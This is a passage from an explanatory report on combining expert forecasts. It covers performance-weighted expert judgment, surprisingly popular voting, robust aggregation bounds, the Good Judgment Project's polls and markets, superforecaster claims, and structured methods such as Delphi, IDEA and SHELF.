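where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that landed in a bin, p is the share that should have, and the sum runs over the four bins. The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck. With 20 seed questions, for example:

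| True values in each bin, lowest to highest | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 |

The last expert's ranges should have contained 18 of the 20 true values but contained only 12. The third expert's ranges contained all 20, so they were probably too wide, which also lowers that expert's score.

The second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with one spread evenly over a range that covers everybody's answers. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Accuracy usually affects the weights much more than informativeness does. In the table, the second expert's accuracy score is about a hundred times the fourth's, while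 halving the width of every range adds less than 0.7 to an expert's informativeness score.

#### Do the weights work on new questions?

Early comparisons strongly favored the weighted panel over the equally weighted one, but they tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that the weighted panel scored higher in 44 of 45 studies. It also did so in 32 of the 33 later studies covered by *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. These comparisons used the model's own score, and the model sets its cut-off at whatever level gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. With these advantages, the weighted panel should win nearly every time, even if past accuracy barely predicted future accuracy.

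A fair test needs questions that played no part in setting the weights. The questions a panel was convened to answer would be ideal, but their true values seldom become known, so researchers set the weights on some of the seed questions and score the panel on the rest. Eggstaff and colleagues did this for 62 studies, using every possible split. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, by researchers who had used the model to forecast sea-level rise, treats the results as clear support for performance weights. Splitting a short list of seed questions leaves few for setting the weights, which may make performance weights do worse, but the test still uses the model's own score.

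*Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* describes a World Health Organization study of the sources of foodborne disease in which performance-weighted panels had the higher combined score in 62% of cases. The combined score hides a trade-off, since equal weights were slightly more accurate statistically and performance weights gave narrower distributions. A user who mainly fears that the true value will fall outside the stated range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

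Distance from the truth is an easier measure to interpret. Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians typically misses by 1.46 times as much as the median of the equally weighted pool, and by 1.65 times as much as the median of the performance-weighted pool. Performance weighting therefore cut the equally weighted pool's typical miss by about 12%, but most of the improvement came from asking experts for whole distributions.

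Critics also object that the accuracy score is not a proper scoring rule, so honest answers may not maximize an expert's expected score, and that the weights depend on which seed questions the analyst chose. Calleo adds that seed questions often cover the same statistic in several regions or years, so one surprise can push many true values into the same bin. In simulations with dependent seed questions, a test that should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three published studies of conflict and economics, 18 to 21 seed questions provided about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The correlated errors that distort experts' forecasts therefore also distort the test of the experts.

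Weighting forecasters by their record probably helps, but by much less than 44 wins in 45 suggests. It should matter most when a small panel includes some very poor forecasters whom the organiser can't identify beforehand. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found this pattern when it applied Cooke's weights to groups of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when the group included unreliable ones.

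### Asking people what others will say

Without seed questions or track records, asking the same people a second question can sometimes identify those who know more. Prelec and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2017. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains that each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

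In the standard example, which appears in *Incorporating Surprisingly Popular Algorithm and Euclidean Distance-based Adaptive Topology into PSO* (2021), people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. About 80% say yes, because they know it as a large and historic city. The other 20% say no, mostly because they know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outnumbered. Suppose those who say yes predict on average that 88% of people will say yes, and those who say no predict 83%. The average prediction is then 87% for yes and 13% for no. The real share for "no" is 20%, which is higher than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

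*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) gives a theorem behind the method for questions with two possible answers. Suppose everyone knows that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 80% would if it weren't. Nobody is sure whether it is, so each person predicts a share between 80% and 95%. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual share is 80%, so "yes" is less common than the average prediction, however large its majority.

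The proof assumes that people know fairly well how opinion would divide in either case, which is a demanding assumption for an unfamiliar technology. The method can also select a mistaken minority's answer. If 10% of people believe a false rumour and everyone expects only 5% to believe it, the rumour is surprisingly popular. With a forecast, unlike a question about a state capital, there may be no group that already knows the answer.

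A similar question can separate shared evidence from private evidence in a forecast of a quantity. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) considers experts who all see one common piece of evidence and each see one private piece. Suppose the truth is the sum of all the pieces. If the common piece is 2 and the private pieces are 1, −3 and 4, the truth is 4. Each expert reports the common piece plus their own, which gives 3, −1 and 6. The mean of these reports is 2.7, and their sum, 8, counts the common piece three times. If the organiser asks the first expert to predict the second's report, the best answer is 2, because the first expert knows the common piece and expects the second's private piece to be zero on average. The organiser can then subtract the two extra copies of the common piece from 8 to get 4.

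More complicated patterns of overlap need more questions, but Frongillo and colleagues prove that one well-chosen question per expert is always enough in their model. But the experts must sometimes predict other people's predictions, and they must know in detail how everyone's evidence fits together. The simple version would be easy to try in a survey.

### Guarantees when nobody knows how the evidence overlaps

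Usually an organiser has only the forecasts and doesn't know how much evidence the forecasters share. A line of theory that began in 2018 looks for formulas that limit the error this can cause. It compares each formula with an ideal forecaster who sees everyone's evidence and knows how it fits together. The formula's regret is the average squared gap between its forecast and the ideal one. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the situations considered.

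Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study two calibrated forecasters whose evidence is independent once the underlying state of the world is fixed. The mean of their forecasts has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, which corresponds to being off by 25 percentage points. This happens, for example, when one person knows the answer and the other knows nothing and always says 50%, so the mean is 75% or 25% when it should be 100% or 0%. Chen and colleagues' formula multiplies the logarithm of each forecaster's odds by 0.585 and adds the results, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds and extremizing it with γ = 1.17. It combines forecasts of 60% and 90% into 82%, whereas their mean is 75%. The formula's worst-case regret is 0.0255, or about 16 percentage points, and no formula can get below 0.0234.

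A guarantee like this limits how badly the formula can do in the worst case, but it doesn't show that the formula will do best on real questions. If two forecasters have seen exactly the same evidence, for example, the plain average is right and γ = 1.17 slightly overshoots. Still, the small factor shows that someone who doesn't know the base rate or the quality of the evidence should extremize only mildly, even when the forecasters' evidence is independent in this sense.

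The guarantee also depends on the evidence being independent. If the evidence may be related in any way, Chen and colleagues show that the best achievable worst-case regret is 0.25, and that ignoring both forecasts and always saying 50% achieves it. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example that shows why. Two people each see a different fair coin flip, and the question is whether the flips differ. Together they know the answer for certain, but each can only say 50%, and no formula can recover the answer from those two forecasts.

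Neyman and Roughgarden rule out such cases by assuming that each new piece of evidence adds less the more one already has. They study forecasts of quantities, and measure how much of the possible improvement over the base rate a formula is guaranteed to capture. With two experts, the mean captures at least 71%, and no formula that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more. An organiser who knows the base rate can guarantee 76% by extremizing the mean away from it. Suppose economic growth averages 3% a year and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. Their mean is 1.3%, and multiplying its distance from 3% by 1.5 gives a forecast of 0.5%. Neyman and Roughgarden's recommended multiplier approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the panel grows.

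The guarantees weaken with more experts, because their evidence can overlap in more ways. With seven experts, the mean is guaranteed to capture only 25% of the possible improvement, and extremizing 31%. With ten, no fixed multiplier can guarantee more than 33%. This holds even if the organiser knows that the experts' evidence is either identical or completely independent, but not which, because the right multiplier for one case does badly in the other.

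When it is unclear how sources of evidence are related, the safest choice is sometimes to use only the best one. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, give the example of a health agency deciding whom to treat for Covid. Patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu, and treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. The agency knows how often each disease causes a cough and how often it causes a fever, but not how often the symptoms occur together. Treating everyone with a cough gives an average value of 8.5 per patient, and treating everyone without a fever gives 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5, because any such rule does worse if the symptoms are related in certain ways. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that relying on the single best source is always the safest strategy when there are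 two possible states and two possible actions. If the agency also has a treatment for flu, it does best by using the cough to decide on one treatment and the fever to decide on the other.

A long record of forecasts made side by side can reveal much more than this worst-case reasoning allows. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two calibrated weather forecasters. The first puts the daily chance of rain at 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 in successive thirds of a season, and the second puts it at 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Because both are calibrated, it must rain on 2/3 of days in the last third, when the first forecaster says 2/3, and in the first third, when the second does. But the first forecaster's 1/3 must also be right on average over the first two thirds of the season, so it can never rain in the middle third, even though both forecasters say 1/3 then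 and any average of their forecasts would also be 1/3. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) shows how to construct calibrated combined forecasts from patterns like this. The method requires data on how often each pair of forecasts occurs, which a weather service can get from its records but the organiser of a poll on a one-off event cannot.

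## How are many people polled, and does skill matter more than numbers?

An organiser can weight people by their record only if somebody has kept one. Some ways of polling a crowd produce such a record, but one-off surveys usually don't. The organisers send the same questions to a list of suitable people, collect answers for a few weeks, and publish the median and the spread. They may pay people for taking part, but they can seldom pay for accuracy, because the outcomes are often years away. A survey can reach a whole profession cheaply, but its forecasts start to go out of date as soon as it closes. Repeating it, as LEAP does, gives a series of snapshots.

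### Prediction polls and prediction markets

In a prediction poll, forecasters can change their probabilities as often as they like until the outcome is known. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes one run by the Good Judgment Project, a research team based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania. The project recruited volunteers through email lists, professional societies, alumni associations and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests and an hour of training before they started. Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in the first season got a $150 gift certificate, and the amount rose to $250 in later seasons. Accurate forecasters earned a place on a leaderboard, and the best were promoted to an elite group, but nobody was paid for accuracy.

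The project scored every forecaster on every day a question was open. If someone said 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the next 50, and the event then happened, their Brier score was the average of 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085. This rewarded people for being right early. For days before a person's first forecast, and for questions they skipped, the project filled in the average score of the other forecasters. People therefore gained nothing on the days they missed by waiting until the answer was obvious, and they couldn't improve their rank just by sticking to easy questions.

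To combine the forecasts of ordinary teams in the last season, the project used only the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question. It took a weighted mean in which the person with the best record counted about 16 times as much as someone with a middling one. Finally, it extremized the result with a power of 1.5, which turns 70% into 78%. The project had estimated these settings from earlier seasons.

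A prediction market needs no such formula, because the latest price is the combined forecast. The project gave each trader $10,000 in play money and ranked traders by how much they had at the end. The market also gives more weight to people who have made profitable trades, since they can afford larger ones later.

Markets differ in who takes the other side of a trade. In a continuous double auction, a trader can buy only if another trader is willing to sell, so a question that interests few people may have a stale price. The economist Robin Hanson designed an alternative in which a computer program always offers to trade. Its price for a "yes" contract that pays $100 is

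price = 100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought, and b controls how much buying it takes to move the price. The project set b at 250. Buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market then costs about $5,500 and raises the price from $50 to about $60. A trader who spent the whole $10,000 on one new question could raise it only to about $66, so even someone who was certain of the answer needed other traders to agree before the price came close to $100.

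### The intelligence community's tournament

The Good Judgment Project began as an entry in the geopolitical tournament that produced the first superforecasters. In 2010 the tournament's sponsor, the US intelligence research agency IARPA, asked academics for ways to improve forecasts by "mathematically aggregating many independent judgments", according to Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015). The resulting programme, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), ran from 2011 to 2015 and supported five university teams. Each team built its own platform and recruited its own forecasters, but all had to answer the same questions.

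The intelligence community chose the questions, which covered topics such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan, changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe, and pandemics. Each of the four seasons lasted about nine months and had between 85 and 147 resolved questions. Half of the questions were open for 82 days or less. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, count over a million forecasts from thousands of the project's volunteers.

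The project won by a wide margin every year. Its leaders, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, credit the wins to finding talented forecasters, training them in probability, putting them in teams, grouping the best ones together, and aggregating forecasts better. Their best algorithm beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of daily forecasts. That figure may not show much skill, because someone who always bets against dramatic change can also be on the right side of 50% most of the time. The comparison with the control group is better evidence, since both groups faced the same questions.

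#### Did the superforecasters stay ahead?

The project picked the top 2% of forecasters purely by their rank at the end of each season, using Brier scores for polls and earnings for markets. These superforecasters then worked in elite teams of about a dozen. If their success had been mostly luck, they should have fallen back toward the average the next year. Mellers and Tetlock expected some decline, but the superforecasters stayed highly accurate year after year, across hundreds of questions.

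The result doesn't isolate skill, though, because promotion also changed how people worked. New superforecasters got stronger teammates and paid travel to workshops they could attend, and either might have offset a natural decline. Ordinary forecasters provide a cleaner test because they mostly stayed in the same kind of poll or market from one season to the next. Atanasov and colleagues found that their ranks in consecutive seasons correlated at 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. So there was real skill, but a single season of about a hundred questions measured it quite roughly. The correlations would probably have been higher if the analysis had included the people who were promoted.

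Rankings were less stable in markets than in polls, perhaps because one large bet can decide how well a trader does that season. But traders who reached the top 2% of a market did about as well in the elite polls as forecasters who had qualified through polls. That comparison included only 21 superforecasters from markets, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Mellers and colleagues also found that accurate forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, and were more willing to look for evidence against their own views. The strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. Superforecasters also made finer distinctions than a typical questionnaire allows, and rounding their forecasts to the nearest 10 percentage points made them significantly less accurate. This is a reason for surveys to let people type in a number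 instead of choosing from a short list of ranges.

### Markets against polls

Economists had good reason to expect prediction markets to outperform polls, because traders can profit by correcting mistaken prices and people who know little have a reason to stay out. To test this, the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a market or to a poll, where they worked alone or in teams. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports the results for 261 events over two seasons. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* notes that the researchers left the superforecasters out.

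Market prices beat the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to accurate people, and then recalibrated the result, the team polls beat the market. The polls' lead was largest early in long questions. Traders have little reason to tie up money in a contract that won't pay for months, while poll forecasters are scored from the first day.

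This was a fair test of the two systems as people then ran them, but the market was a continuous double auction with a few hundred traders, which is close to the worst case for that design. In the third season the project ran such an auction alongside Hanson's automated version, again with random assignment. On the scale from 0 to 1, the automated market scored 0.106 and the auction 0.123 over 147 questions. The auction did worst on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened. Atanasov and colleagues then compared the automated market with team polls in the fourth season, on 136 questions. They ran both with ordinary forecasters and with superforecasters. Their scores, halved to fit the same scale, were:

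| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Poll, simple mean | 0.114 | 0.083 |
| Poll, weighted and extremized | 0.102 | 0.078 |
| Automated market | 0.108 | 0.087 |

Among ordinary forecasters, the market ranked between the simple and the weighted poll, as in the earlier experiment. But the difference between the market and the weighted poll was no longer statistically significant in either group. Part of the remaining difference came from extremizing, the last step of the polls' algorithm. When the researchers extremized the superforecasters' market prices with a power of 1.32, the value they already used for the superforecasters' polls, the market's score improved from 0.087 to 0.081. The traders' information was about as good as the poll's, but the price had stayed too close to 50%, as one might expect when moving it takes so much money.

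Trading may not be necessary to get that information. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, asked traders to state their beliefs as well as trade on them. When aggregated well, the stated beliefs were as accurate as the market prices, and combining the two was more accurate than either alone.

All these markets used play money. A large market with real stakes might do better, but the evidence is thin. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports that the 1,141 resolved markets at Hypermind, a prediction company, were calibrated to within one percentage point on average, which put them level with two much larger betting platforms. But the figures are the company's own, and the platforms didn't all ask the same questions.

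### Small crowds of proven forecasters

In the table, scores differ more between the two crowds than between the methods of combining forecasts. Replacing ordinary forecasters with superforecasters lowered the Brier score by about a fifth in both markets and polls, although the ordinary crowds were more than three times as large. The plain average of 139 superforecasters (0.083) beat the best weighted combination of 430 ordinary forecasters (0.102). The two crowds' weighted polls were about equally well calibrated. The superforecasters' advantage came from being better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so recalibrating the larger crowd's forecasts could not have given it the same advantage.

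The number of superforecasters polled made little difference. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the superforecasters' average using fewer of the ten teams. With two teams, or about 26 people, the score worsened from 0.083 to 0.088. All ten of the two-team samples still beat the 430 ordinary forecasters.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of selection. The ordinary crowd had already lost its best members to the elite group, and 62% of the ordinary forecasters were newcomers, with no record from earlier seasons that an algorithm could use. The superforecasters also benefited from working with one another. An organiser who picked the best 26 people from an intact crowd might gain less. But the gap is large, and it also appeared in markets, where the superforecasters traded individually.

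#### When do five people beat fifty?

Mannes, Soll and Larrick studied a simpler version of the same choice in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014). Their "select crowd" is the plain average of the judgments of a few people with the best records. In the paper's simulations of 50 judges, averaging about five was a robust strategy and the exact number made little difference, according to Tisdall's university lecture slides, *Evidence-based Decision Making* (2026).

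The formula for correlated errors shows why. Suppose that five people in a crowd of 50 are typically off by 10, while the other 45 are less accurate. The typical error of the average is then:

| Typical error of the other 45 | Correlation of errors | Average of all 50 | Average of the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 0 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, five people already give most of the benefit of averaging, so adding 45 weaker judges mainly adds their larger errors. The whole crowd is more accurate than the five if errors are unrelated, because more of the guesses then fall on opposite sides of the truth. It is also more accurate if everyone is about equally good, because selecting the best people then gains little. A single expert can beat both groups, but only if that person is far better than the rest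 and everyone tends to err in the same direction. For example, if one judge is typically off by 5 and four are typically off by 10, with a correlation of 0.9, their average is typically off by 8.6, compared with 5 for the best judge alone.

All this assumes that the organiser can identify the best five. If the record is too short and the five chosen are no better than the other 45, their average is off by about 10 (first row of the table), which is worse than using everyone. In the simulations, longer records improved the choice, though each extra question helped less than the one before. Averaging five people instead of relying on the top one also gives some protection in case the top scorer was just lucky. Most people don't seem to appreciate this. When Mannes and colleagues asked, people expected the single best expert and a small team of experts to be about equally accurate.

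Skill matters more than numbers once a crowd has a few dozen members, provided enough questions have resolved to measure it. The Good Judgment Project had thousands of volunteers and about a hundred questions a year that resolved within months. For a question about 2040, an organiser has to assume that people who forecast well over three months also forecast well over fifteen years, which ACE couldn't test.

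### Superforecasters against experts

Superforecasters became famous more for reportedly beating professionals than for beating ordinary volunteers. The best-known claim is that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret material. It comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who attributed it to a participant in the project. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, looked for the evidence behind the claim.

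The main source is a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues, who compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with prices from a prediction market on the intelligence community's classified network. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. IARPA had helped to set up the market in 2010. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, estimate that it received 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ran out in 2020.

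That method combined forecasts from everyone in the project's polls, most of whom were ordinary volunteers rather than superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirmed this in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, on behalf of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and admitted that the company's website had added to the confusion. They also noted that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so his 30% probably came from somewhere else. Atanasov and colleagues repeated the claim in 2024, after this correction.

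A more serious problem is that the volunteers' forecasts were weighted by past accuracy and extremized, which by itself improves accuracy, while the analysts' forecasts were plain market prices. In IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin report that the volunteers' advantage shrank to about 10%, and was not statistically significant, when they compared the analysts' market with a market of volunteers. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The researchers had also picked the winning formula after seeing the results of about twenty, although several others came within 2% of it.

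The analysts may not have been forecasting within their expertise. They chose which questions to answer, and one reply to Leech and Yagudin's review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble for fun. The study therefore gives good evidence that a well-processed poll of volunteers can beat a thinly traded market of government analysts, but little evidence about whether superforecasters beat people who know the subject.

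Another comparison, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), set the classified market against the analysts' written reports on 99 forecasts, and the market was more accurate. But the reports expressed uncertainty in phrases such as "it is likely that", so the researchers asked a few other analysts to read each report and estimate the probability it implied. Leech and Yagudin cite a critique showing that readers who were good forecasters extracted much more accurate forecasts from the reports. The readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the result is due to the reports and how much to their readers.

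Outside intelligence analysis, Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compared skilled forecasters and experts on the same questions. They are nearly certain that top forecasters beat the general public and simple statistical models, but the results against experts are much closer. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. In another project, on 217 questions about infectious diseases, experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the average of the experts. The experts had volunteered to make forecasts, so they may have been better at it than their colleagues.

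Crowds have beaten experts in some cases and done worse in others. Users of the Metaculus website beat a panel of experts at predicting US Covid cases and deaths. But in February 2022, days before the battle for Kyiv, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city, although US intelligence had been warning of an invasion since December.

Some participants in the infectious disease project were both experts and experienced forecasters, and they were the most accurate group. If that holds elsewhere, an organiser might do better to give experts practice at forecasting and score their forecasts than to choose between experts and experienced forecasters.

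## How does structured exchange between experts work?

When people answer a poll separately, each person's knowledge affects the combined forecast only through their own number. If one member of a ten-person panel has read a report that would change everyone else's mind, a plain average gives that person's forecast a tenth of the weight. In a structured exchange, the other nine can hear about the report before they give their final answers. The rules vary by method, but all are meant to share knowledge without letting the loudest or most senior person decide the result.

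### A Delphi study, step by step

The organiser of a Delphi study starts by choosing a panel. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend between five and 20 experts who know different parts of the subject. Variety matters because experts who all have the same information have nothing to tell one another. Size seems to matter less. One experiment compared Delphi groups of five, seven, nine and 11 people, another compared groups of three, seven and 11, and neither found clear differences in accuracy.

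In the classical version, panel members use the first questionnaire only to list the issues they consider important, and the organiser turns the lists into questions. Most organisers now skip this step. Each expert then answers the questions alone and sends the answers, ideally with reasons, to the organiser. The organiser hides the names and sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the range that holds the middle half of the estimates, along with some or all of the reasons. The experts read it and answer again.

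Suppose five experts estimate how many large data centers a region will open by 2030. Their answers in two rounds might look like this:

| Expert | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 14 |
| B | 30 | 18 |
| C | 32 | 20 |
| D | 35 | 20 |
| E | 41 | 33 |
| Mean | 30 | 21 |
| Median | 32 | 20 |

After the first round, the organiser reports a median of 32 and a middle range of 30 to 35, and shares the reasons given by A and E, whose answers fall outside that range. A has learned that the grid operator has ordered only enough transformers to connect 15 sites by 2030. E expects some companies to generate their own power. B, C and D had counted building permits and didn't know about the transformers, so they cut their estimates by 12 to 15. They stay a little above 15 because they find E's argument plausible.

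If 18 centers open, the exchange has cut the median's error from 14 to 2. No average of the first answers would have come so close, because only A's number reflected the shortage. But if the organiser had sent back only the median and the range, B, C and D would have had no reason to change their forecasts, and A might have moved up toward 32. The exchange can also make the forecast worse, because panelists move toward the reason they find most persuasive, which may be wrong. If the operator had since found another supplier and 31 centers opened, A's outdated reason would have increased the median's error from 1 to 11.

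In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright tested how seeing other people's reasons affects forecasts. Participants answered again after seeing either no feedback, the group's averages, or the others' reasons without the averages. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. People in the other two conditions made larger changes, which did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate.

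Traditionally, only experts with unusual estimates have to explain them. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from everybody, because people can arrive at similar numbers in different ways. B, C and D, by contrast, agreed closely because they had all counted the same permits, and a reader who knew that would give their agreement less weight.

The organiser repeats the cycle until the answers stop changing much, which may happen well before the experts agree. If A still answers 14 and E still answers 33 after a third round, they probably have real grounds for their views, and Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to add rounds to try to force a consensus. Finding out why the two differ may take an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents study their disagreement together. Three rounds are generally enough. In one experiment estimates improved up to the fourth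 round, and in another they improved up to the third and then got worse. Some experts also drop out after every round, and they may be the busiest rather than the least able.

Finally, the organiser takes the mean or median of the last set of answers. Everyone gets equal weight because few panels have the track records needed to weight experts differently. Experts' ratings of their own expertise are a poor substitute for track records, since they were related to accuracy in some Delphi studies but not in others.

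### Nominal groups, IDEA and SHELF

Other methods let the experts talk to each other. In the nominal group technique, which Van de Ven and Delbecq introduced in the early 1970s, people write down estimates alone, discuss them around a table, and then write down final estimates alone. The organiser averages the final estimates. The data-center experts would know that the lowest estimate came from A and could question A about the transformers on the spot. But an eloquent member could sway the others, as in an ordinary meeting.

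The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", combines discussion with some of Delphi's anonymity. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues suggest 10 to 20 participants with varied backgrounds in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. After making a private first estimate, everyone receives a graph of the answers, labelled with codenames. A facilitator then leads a discussion by email, by phone or in person, asking questions such as what could make the true figure very high. Participants share evidence and clear up misreadings of the question, but they don't have to agree. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and an analyst averages them.

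For quantities, IDEA uses four questions. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in their range. The extremes come first so that experts don't fix on a best guess and then put too narrow a range around it. Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst widens or narrows the ranges to a common level before comparing them. If an expert's best guess is 20 and they are 60% sure of a range from 14 to 29, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60 to get an 80% range of 12 to 32.

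Hemming and colleagues illustrate the protocol with experts who estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef in Australia. The mean of the first estimates was 10.16. Three people changed their answers after the discussion, and the mean fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. Using the median of the first estimates would have achieved most of this improvement without a discussion. All the experts except one had started at 0.50 or below, so the median was no higher than 0.50.

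The Sheffield method, SHELF, is a package of documents, templates and software that Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed at the University of Sheffield. Unlike the other methods, it requires the group to agree. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends four to eight experts, who usually meet for a workshop. Each expert privately writes down a range outside which the true value would be very surprising, then a median and quartiles. The facilitator reveals everyone's answers, and the experts explain their differences, referring where possible to a dossier of evidence they have all read. The group then agrees on one probability distribution.

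Experts who start far apart seldom end up with the same beliefs, so the facilitator instead asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. A and E could keep their estimates of 14 and 33, as long as they agreed that such an observer might, for example, give a median of 21 and a one in four chance of more than 27.

The process is slow. In 2014 O'Hagan led a workshop at which five experts estimated how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over in the UK would have in 2035. Training, a practice exercise and a review of the evidence took up the whole morning, and work on that one quantity began at 14:15.

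| Method | Are names hidden? | Do people talk? | Is consensus required? | Who produces the final number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Yes | No, they write through the organiser | No, though some organisers aim for it | The organiser averages the last answers |
| Nominal group | Not during discussion, but final estimates are private | Yes, between two private estimates | No | The organiser averages the last answers |
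| IDEA | Estimates carry codenames | Yes, with a facilitator | No | An analyst averages the second estimates |
| SHELF | Not in the room, but the written record leaves out who said what | Yes, with a facilitator | Yes, on an impartial observer's view | The group agrees on a distribution |

The designers sometimes respond to similar worries about bias in opposite ways. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until after the first estimates, because people anchor on any figures they see. SHELF's experts study the dossier beforehand, because otherwise they might rely on whatever evidence comes to mind most easily. Both arguments are reasonable, and there is little data to decide between them. *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, which compares existing guidelines, found that almost all such choices lacked empirical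 support.

### Is Delphi more accurate than a meeting or an average?

Delphi has the longest experimental record of the four. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed studies comparing it with other methods. Delphi did better than averages of separately collected judgments in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary group meetings in five studies and worse in one. Their later summary mentions one tie in the comparison with meetings, but their study-by-study account lists two, plus a study in which Delphi did better on almanac questions and worse on forecasts.

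Some of the 12 wins are weak. Only five of the studies found a statistically significant improvement, and two of those may have analysed the same data. In five others, Delphi did better most of the time, or by a margin that could have been due to chance. The remaining two found an advantage only under certain conditions. In one, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field, but less accurate on other questions.

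If Delphi made no difference, and each study were equally likely to favor either side, a record of at least 12 to two would occur less than 1% of the time. Counting the two conditional wins as ties and the two overlapping papers as one reduces the record to nine to two, which would still occur by chance only about 3% of the time. So the tally is some evidence that Delphi helps, at least in settings like those of the experiments.

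Most of those settings were very different from expert forecasting. Participants were typically students answering almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter. As early as 1968, RAND ran ten experiments in which students from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 14 groups of 11 to 30 people, answered about 350 general-knowledge questions. In a later study, students forecast the winning margins of college football games, and Delphi helped more with a game they knew a lot about. Some experiments used very few questions. In the two studies where Delphi was less accurate than averaging, it did worse on seven of eight questions and three of four.

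A tally also counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one, and a study with four questions the same as one with hundreds. The procedures differed too, since some panels exchanged reasons and others saw only an average. Many of the comparisons were between a panel's last answers and its first. In two experiments, some people answered again without any feedback, and they did as well as the Delphi panels or better. Some of the improvement in other studies may therefore come from thinking about the question twice.

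Comparisons of Delphi with nominal groups are even less conclusive. Rowe and Wright list two studies in which nominal groups did better, one in which Delphi did better, and three with no notable difference.

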